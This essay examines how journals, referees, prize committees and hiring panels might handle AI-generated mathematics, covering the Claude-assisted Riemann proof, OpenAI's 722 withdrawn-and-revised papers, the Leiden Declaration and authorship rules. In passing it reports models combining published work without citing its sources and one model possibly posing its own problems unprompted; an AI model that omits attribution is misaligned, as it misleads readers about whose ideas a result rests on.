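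The London Mathematical Society already had rules for proofs that rely on a computer. Its *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to state where they used the computer, comment their code properly, and either deposit it in an established repository or submit it with the paper. Under the American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017), papers should similarly give enough detail for experts to validate the proof. Asking for comments is reasonable when a referee might read the code, but somebody would have to understand the proof before they could add useful comments to Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

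OpenAI's October release is a good argument for demanding formalisation wherever it is feasible. None of the papers OpenAI withdrew had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expects most of the October papers to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reported that he is worried about the papers without a formalisation, which are more than half of the total. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the formalised papers first. Journals could similarly review formalised papers first without refusing the others.

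A strict requirement for Lean code would be hardest on fields missing from Lean's library and on people who can't use a capable AI model. But whoever submits an AI-generated proof presumably had access to such a model, so an editor can fairly ask more of them than of someone who found a proof by hand. The editor should also ask whether the code follows the argument in the paper, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code does not.

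### What referees still have to judge

If Lean has accepted a proof, referees can skip most of the line-by-line checking. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the informal one and decide whether the result is new and worth publishing.

Referees may find it harder to judge whether a result is important. Mathematicians normally work on a question because somebody wants the answer, but referees can no longer assume that anyone does. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in the October papers were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anybody at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. A surprising answer may still be valuable even if nobody was interested in the question.

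Referees also have to decide whether readers can learn anything from the paper. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that someone who follows every line of a paper should end up with a deep understanding of why the result is true. He accepts that a computer is much pickier than he is, but he didn't yet understand the Riemann proof. Referees who leave the checking to Lean may not read closely enough to tell whether the paper explains its result, so editors may have to ask at least one referee to judge only that.

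Referees for the London Mathematical Society (LMS) have to do all of this without AI. The society treats uploading a manuscript to an AI tool as misconduct. Referees may use AI only to improve the wording of a report they have already written, and they must declare it. The Leiden Declaration is more flexible. It tells referees to follow the publisher's rules and, where those allow AI, to be open about how they used it.

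The ban is sensible for confidential manuscripts, which an AI company might store or use for training. It makes less sense for a paper that is already public, as all the October papers are. ChatGPT could describe the Navier–Stokes mismatches when asked about the right passages, and that kind of help would be useful to referees. The LMS last updated its policy in November 2025, before papers like these existed.

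Referees shouldn't let a model make the decision. Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results from October. According to 24tv.ua, its output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or submit without a full expert audit. An editor who received this as a referee's report would still need the expert audit. A referee would do better to ask the model to identify a specific mistake and then check whether it is there.

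### Where to publish, and how to correct mistakes

When the Leiden Declaration came out, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned that inaccurate AI-generated drafts are easy to produce and that later results could build on them, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Within OpenAI's October release, later results did build on inaccurate drafts.

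On 7 October, the day after posting the 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a single sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Each withdrawn paper now carries a note explaining the gap. According to Infobae, OpenAI revised another 14 papers to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

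At the end of November there were still three withdrawals, or 0.4% of the release. This rate is low, but it reflects only mistakes that somebody has noticed, and many of the papers have probably had very few readers.

Few journals could have reacted within a day, because a journal usually investigates before it retracts a paper, and an investigation can take months. After a retraction, the journal leaves the paper online, marks it as retracted and publishes the reason. The LMS journals follow the principles of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors on such cases. Although the process is slow, it lets a journal retract a paper even if the author objects.

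On arXiv, authors correct their own papers by posting a new version, and readers can still open the old ones. They can also withdraw a paper and give a reason, and by September 2024 authors had done so more than 14,000 times. Moderators don't referee submissions. If an author ignores a mistake, a critic's main option is to post another paper pointing it out.

OpenAI posted its papers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can see every change to a file. The company corrected its papers quickly, explained the changes, and promised to withdraw anything it couldn't fix. But it decides what counts as a mistake and could delete the whole collection. The papers have an open-source licence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so a university or mathematical society could keep its own copy. Using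 scientific repositories, as AGMAI recommends, would also deal with this problem.

Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples has built a website for AI-generated mathematics. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposed that mathematicians use the site to examine, discuss and correct results in public, and eventually validate them. Someone who spots a mistake on page 90 could report it without refereeing the rest of the paper, which would make better use of people's time than a conventional review. However, the site doesn't increase the number of experts, and those experts may prefer to check famous results. It would help most if it also recorded which papers depend on which, so that when someone finds an error in one paper, readers of the papers that depend on it are told too.

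A company could post a proof on arXiv straight away, let people correct it in public, and submit it to a journal once it is readable. Journals would then spend their referees' time on the papers that had attracted the most interest.

### Culture and values

The Leiden Declaration calls on mathematicians to go further and demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. It says press releases and blog posts can support peer review but can't replace it. In a June blog post, also titled *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematician David Bachman objected that recommendations like these protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He thought the Declaration described the values well, but argued that preserving a culture unchanged through a major technological shift usually fails, and that mathematicians should develop new standards for publication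 instead.

Bachman's main example was a proof too long for anyone to read. He imagined that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be 10 billion lines long, and asked whether mathematicians should reject it even if a computer had verified it. He complained that the Declaration didn't address this question. Five months later Alpöge published his proof, which is almost 600 times shorter than the imagined one but still far too long to read.

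Supporters of the Declaration could reply that understanding is one of the values, not just a custom. It says that proofs should show why a conclusion is true, as well as that it is true. The Declaration also suggests a partial answer to Bachman's question, since a journal that required a human description of the central argument would hold back the Riemann proof until somebody could write one. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* reports that following the Declaration's principles improved its authors' understanding of their subject and their relationships with colleagues. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an August essay with the same title as the October meeting, calls the Declaration "an excellent starting point". Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* reported that even Christoph Sorger, the International Mathematical Union's secretary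 general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

Bachman is right that peer review is a means to an end. Lean has already checked the Riemann proof, but referees also judge whether a result matters and whether the paper explains it. A journal could therefore rely on the Lean check for correctness and publish the first good explanation of the proof, with a link to a permanent copy of the code. That article might also count as the qualifying publication that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires for its prize.

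## Giving credit for results found with AI

If a journal publishes the first good explanation of the Riemann proof, its editor will have to decide whose names go on it. Levent Alpöge announced the proof, but Claude found much of the argument. On 24 November three mathematicians started a collective project on Terence Tao's blog to rewrite it in a form people can understand. Internazionale's *L'ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) reported that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

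In the past, the person who found a proof usually signed the paper, got credit for solving the problem, won any prize, and improved their chances of getting a job. With an AI-generated proof, the same person may not qualify for all four, and a sensible rule for deciding one may be a bad rule for another.

The organisers of the October meeting put recognition and early careers on the programme, but the accounts in the Hindustan Times and Infobae contain no speaker's proposal on either. The participants they quote talked mostly about the companies. In remarks that Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος took from *The Guardian*, Jon Keating later drew a comparison with particle physics while wondering how mathematicians might work together. He wasn't discussing how to share credit, but his comparison comes closest to a proposal because physicists have long experience of crediting hundreds of people for one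 result. The detailed proposals come from elsewhere, mainly the Harvard summit held a week before the London meeting.

### Who signs the paper

Under the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, only people can be authors, and credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems". One reason is that authors who take credit for a result also answer for its correctness, and mathematicians judge merit on that basis. Another is that models learn from published mathematics and often fail to cite the work they combine, so listing a model as an author can hide whose ideas it used. The Declaration therefore asks authors to actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and to say in the paper if they can't attribute the result satisfactorily.

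Most publishers also exclude AI authors, for more practical reasons. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science, goes further by requiring every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the whole paper. It doesn't accept collective authorship, so a company can't be an author either, according to *Quick clarification on authorship* on Silicon Reckoner, the blog of Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped to write the Declaration.

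OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and "OpenAI" is the only author listed on its May paper on Erdős's distance conjecture. Sébastien Bubeck told the Computational Complexity bloggers that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the few people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. The company gave a different reason in the summer, when it announced ten more results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its system had generated the arguments, and claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code and took responsibility for correctness.

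Bubeck's reason was that too many people had contributed to name only some of them. The later reason was that no person had found the proofs. Physicists avoided Bubeck's difficulty in the paper on the Higgs boson by putting "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and listing nearly three thousand people at the end. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the Computational Complexity post, thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes in a journal, and should name at least one person to handle legal matters.

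Another of the Declaration's authors complained to Harris that OpenAI was being "very clever and extremely political" by taking all the responsibility and none of the credit. This is partly a complaint about motives, which are hard to judge from outside. As for responsibility, OpenAI promised that the ten proofs were correct, but the Declaration also makes authors responsible for complete and accurate citations. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model seemed to lag far behind people in academic rigour, and that many experts who read the nearly 250-page paper became frustrated with it.

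A company can do some of what an author does. OpenAI repaired and withdrew papers in October, and unlike a model it can sign a copyright form. But a company can't give a talk about a proof and take questions, and readers stuck partway through a long proof need to know whom to ask. Revue21's *Maths et IA* describes the October papers as having no authors to sign them.

Anthropic treats Claude as the author. When the company announced its own disproof of Erdős's conjecture, a reader of Computational Complexity remarked that there was now a "Claude" among the authors. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) calls the write-up "Claude's paper". The company doesn't argue for this choice there, but its description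 of the work makes the reason easy to see. Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and then sent it encouragement such as "keep going", so it would be strange to name him as the author. Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Two developed the main ideas, 13 gave them suggestions, 30 tried ideas of their own and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the first draft.

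However, nobody can hold Claude to account. One of Harris's readers argued that accountability is meaningful only if it can affect whoever is accountable, and that it doesn't affect software on a server. Another reader suggested listing the AI as a co-author anyway. The ACM already holds each human author responsible for the entire paper, so a person would still be responsible.

That would work, but so would a sentence in the paper. An author could write that a model found the argument in sections 2 to 5 and that she has checked it. Readers wouldn't think she had found the proof herself, which deals with OpenAI's worry about misrepresentation, and they would still have someone to hold responsible. The Declaration's rule on who signs therefore seems the best of the three, provided that authors also follow its rule on disclosure. Harris accepts that reserving authorship for people is a political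 position that doesn't follow from any universal definition of an author, but mathematicians can still prefer it because it keeps somebody answerable.

Fortnow thinks a model becomes a tool once a company releases it, so an outsider who uses it to solve an open problem needn't add the company as an author, even if it took only one prompt. By this rule, OpenAI could claim authorship of a proof its staff obtained from an unreleased model, but not if a customer obtained the same proof from the released model a month later. Fortnow also imagined writing a paper by email with a student, then learning that the student had mostly pasted his emails into ChatGPT and sent back the replies. He would remove the student's name, though he would feel odd being the sole author. Stating clearly what ChatGPT contributed would remove much of the awkwardness.

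### Who solved the problem

The Lean and Mathlib organisations wrote of "Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" and congratulated him, Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported. Alpöge gave himself less credit. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

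Steven Strogatz of Cornell University described the pair as a skilled jockey riding a very fast horse. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released the proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible exposition first. Tao noted that there was at least a human author to consult, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Consulting Alpöge helps readers understand the strategy, which he chose, but helps less with the steps he can't yet explain.

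It is most accurate to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis together. A journal can refuse to list a model as an author and still acknowledge its contribution, and newspapers and textbooks don't have to follow the journal's rule.

People who laid the groundwork for a result also have a claim to credit. Keating said that OpenAI's October result on the zeta function used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. In a September blog post, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that he felt the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a loss, partly because much of the news about it left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had contributed key ideas.

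The October papers cite Osamu Fujino of Kyoto University more than anyone else, with 120 citations in 37 papers, according to a count reported in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. But readers can't tell from a citation whether the model took a routine formula or the main idea from Fujino. Anthropic's August announcement is more helpful because it names the researchers whose results Claude combined and explains how those results fit together.

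András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, wants people to keep complaints about attribution separate from complaints about competition. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), five days before the London meeting, that mathematics exists to advance public knowledge, and that researchers' enjoyment of working on a problem doesn't justify keeping AI away from it. He also thinks mathematicians exaggerate how well they used to behave. Some were upset that OpenAI started working on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were making progress. Juhász replied that people have always raced each other, and that he thinks twice before discussing his own projects. He did not excuse OpenAI's alleged failures of attribution and confidentiality, which the company partly denies.

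His distinction usefully identifies what a competitor can do wrong. Starting work on a rival's problem is allowed, but using an idea told in confidence or leaving out a source is not. However, the distinction offers little protection to a slower competitor. In the autumn a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger ones, as Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts from a post by Tao. If the companies cited her properly, they did nothing wrong by Juhász's standard. The same would have been true if they had announced a week earlier, but she might then have lost the main result of her project. Human rivals usually needed months too, so a researcher had some time to finish.

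### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Martin Bridson, its president, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that conversations were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The people who wrote the rules had little reason to plan for a solution found with AI. When the institute launched the prizes in 2000, Alain Connes called the seven problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

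Bridson doesn't have to decide soon. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that any award has to wait for the institute's verification process. The institute's rules also require a two-year wait after publication, so if a journal published an account of the proof in January 2027, that wait would end in January 2029.

The publication rule could cause trouble when the person who finds a proof doesn't write the paper. The mathematicians rewriting the Riemann proof on Tao's blog might be the first to produce something a journal would accept, and they would then have written the qualifying paper without having found the proof. The institute could give them the prize, split it between them and Alpöge, or treat their paper only as evidence that he deserves it. The last option seems fairest if the prize is for solving the problem, though the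 people who make a proof understandable ought to receive something too.

The institute could also decide that nobody has earned the prize. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph for helicopters but have nothing to do with mountaineering. This is a good argument if the prize honours a personal feat, but less so if the institute wanted the problems solved, since one now has been. Alpöge's contribution was also more than trivial.

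The prize money matters less than it did in 2000. AI companies are using tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium problems, according to BBC estimates cited in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. A $1 million prize won't persuade them to start or stop, so the institute's choice will mainly show mathematicians what it thinks is worth honouring. Credit was a problem before AI. The only Millennium prize the institute has awarded went to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and he refused it, saying Richard Hamilton's contribution was as great as his own.

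The institute nearly had to choose between two proofs, one found with AI and one without. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, circulated a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford who had used no AI. According to Internazionale, Vakil reported about eight hours later that mathematicians, helped by AI models, had found problems in the draft, and Masullo is revising it.

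### What counts towards a job

Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that younger researchers are the most worried, because departments have judged mathematicians by how well they solve problems. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* points out that AI can now solve many of the problems that a supervisor would have given a doctoral student. A student who plans to spend three years on one of them could see a company publish the answer in the second year.

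Baker is concerned about the committees that read these students' applications. He sits on several editorial boards and sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the quality of the mathematics and ignore how much of it came from AI. He agrees, but asks who will then judge what the author did. Hiring committees have taken publication in a prestigious journal as evidence that a paper is good, and good papers as evidence that their author is a good mathematician. If journals do as Baker expects, publication will still be evidence of a good paper, but a good paper will not be evidence of its author's ability when a model could have written it. The committee, which may include nobody from the candidate's field, will then have to assess that ability itself.

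Disclosure statements would help, but more than half of the papers in Hendrik De Bie's September sample had none. Applicants also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI if their competitors don't.

The 32 mathematicians at the Harvard summit tackled the problem by widening what committees look at. The report from Harvard CMSA recommends credit for exposition that simplifies a proof or reveals new structure, and specifically for turning a verified AI-generated proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. It also recommends credit for:

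- formalisation
- new questions and conjectures
- opening up new research directions
- maintaining shared projects and creating resources that others use
- finding new ways to do mathematics with AI

Departments should write these into the criteria they use for hiring and promotion, and take them into account when they admit graduate students.

The summit also called on mathematicians to stop placing primary value on being the first to prove a result, particularly when someone could get the argument from AI with relatively little work. It recommended that a paper using a theorem cite whichever reference will help the reader most. If mathematicians followed this, a clear explanation of one of OpenAI's October results could collect most of the citations, which its author could show to a hiring committee. Mathematicians would still need to cite the original somewhere, or they would repeat the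 failure of attribution that the Leiden Declaration criticizes.

Some of the advice is for people applying now. Candidates might submit an explanatory video, a statement about how they communicate mathematics, or examples of exposition for different audiences. Departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans, presumably because a model could settle the planned problems before the candidate started on them. The summit also asks departments to value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. This would protect people like Stadlmann, who learned a great deal from a proof that a company then surpassed.

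For large groups, the summit suggests that papers state what each person did, as they do in the laboratory sciences, using roles such as investigation, analysis, validation, writing, review, editing and obtaining funds. Where the roles aren't clearly distinct, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if Lean or an AI model has checked it. The summit also says mathematics works best when authors can summarise their work clearly and answer technical questions. This standard is close to Tao's test, and Alpöge's four-page note would not yet meet it.

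The London press accounts don't contradict these recommendations, but they don't show that speakers supported them either. If hundreds of people worked on one proof, as Keating pictured, they would need something like the Harvard author roles. Rewarding digestion with jobs and promotion would help close the incentive gap that Tao described at Stanford. There is probably some disagreement about working with AI companies. The summit's recommendations include sustained partnerships with industry and rewards for people who find new ways to use AI. Ana Caraiani, whose association shuns commercial AI companies, might prefer the summit's recommendation that mathematicians keep ways of contributing that don't depend on AI.

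AI can do several of the things on the Harvard list, which makes them weaker grounds for credit. A model can write a readable explanation or translate a proof into Lean, and a committee that rewards this work may soon receive many applications that cite it. Live Science's opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* suggests rewarding the judgement needed to tell important results from correct but boring ones. Judgement is better to reward than volume, but it is harder to see in a list of publications. Baker expects good teaching and exposition to count for more, and research ability alone not to be enough. He points out that most universities employ so many mathematicians because undergraduates need to take their courses, and those students will still need teachers.

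### Subtracting what AI can do

Qi Guo of Renmin University of China has proposed a much stricter test in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026). Under this test, anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. The remainder might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory, or the author's acceptance of responsibility. Guo would also count a clear account of failed attempts and of how the author used AI slightly in the paper's favour.

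Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the prose. The proposal's main attraction is that it answers Baker's question without relying on applicants to be honest. An applicant who hid that a model proved a lemma would gain nothing, because the committee would subtract the lemma anyway.

The subtraction would be difficult to carry out. A committee can't just ask a current model to prove the theorem, because the model may have learned the proof from the paper or may find it online. The committee would need a model trained before the paper appeared and cut off from the internet. That would at least settle which year's tools to use. Otherwise a theorem that was beyond every model in 2025 might earn no credit in 2027, and older mathematicians would lose credit for most of their careers.

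Cost is a smaller obstacle. If a department shortlisted six people and tested ten papers from each, one attempt at each paper's main theorem would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, based on the $100 to $1,000 per result estimated for OpenAI's October papers. But one failed attempt would prove little, and success would depend on how much help the committee gave. If the committee supplied the key definition from the paper, the model might do the rest easily, which would suggest that the definition was the real contribution. Guo would accept that conclusion, but the committee would need to know the subject well to reach it, and members who knew it that well could probably judge the paper without running the model.

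Guo's rule also conflicts with the Harvard advice about independent proofs. A student who spends a year proving something that a model can prove overnight has added little to the literature, and Guo is right to give the paper little credit as research. But the student may have learned to tell a promising approach from a hopeless one, which she will need when she supervises students or checks a model's work. Guo's rule is about papers, and a committee that used it to judge people would overlook what the student learned. The rule would be more useful for awarding prizes for a particular result, where what the winner learned doesn't matter.

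### A student, a model and a colleague

Suppose Nadia, a doctoral student, notices a pattern in some examples and asks whether it always holds. She gives the question to a model that anyone can buy access to, and it finds a proof overnight. Her colleague Tom formalises the proof in Lean, works out the main idea and writes a clear explanation.

Under the Leiden Declaration, Nadia and Tom can both sign the paper, but they must disclose what the model did, and both answer for the proof and its citations. The ACM would accept Tom as an author, and Nadia too if she helped write the paper and could take responsibility for all of it. By OpenAI's reasoning, neither should claim to have authored the proof. Fortnow would treat a released model as a tool, so OpenAI wouldn't necessarily sign it either, and the proof could end up with no author.

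If Tom and Nadia followed Anthropic's practice, the proof would carry the model's name, a separate explanatory note might carry Tom's, and the announcement would name Nadia as the person who typed the prompt. Anthropic credited its staff in roughly this way in August. This would be much less fair to Nadia than it was to Sumner, because she came up with her own question, while Sumner had given Claude a famous problem from 1859.

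To record who solved the problem, it is enough to write that Nadia asked the question, the model proved the theorem and Tom explained it. If there had been a prize on the Clay institute's terms, Tom's article could be the qualifying publication even though he neither asked the question nor found the answer. If Nadia had posted her question online and a stranger had run the model first, then under Juhász's distinction the stranger would have to cite her but not wait for her.

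The rules differ most in how they would affect Tom's career. A department following the Harvard report would give him credit for the formalisation and the explanation. Guo lists both formal verification and reorganising an exposition among the strengths of AI tools, so under Guo's rule Tom would get credit only for what a standard model couldn't have done, which might be the main idea or nothing. Nadia would do well under either rule, unless a model would have produced the same question unprompted. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of its own problems in October.

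A hiring committee that saw only a good theorem in a good journal, signed by two people, would have Baker's problem. A statement of roles would help. The Harvard report's example roles don't quite cover asking the question, but "conceptualisation" does. That role is in CRediT, the standard list that the ACM recommends for acknowledgements. Nadia could claim conceptualisation, Tom could claim validation and writing, and the paper could state that the model found the proof.

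The committee would still want to know whether Nadia understands her theorem. Departments usually ask shortlisted candidates to give a talk, so the committee could ask her to talk about the proof and take questions, as in Tao's test.
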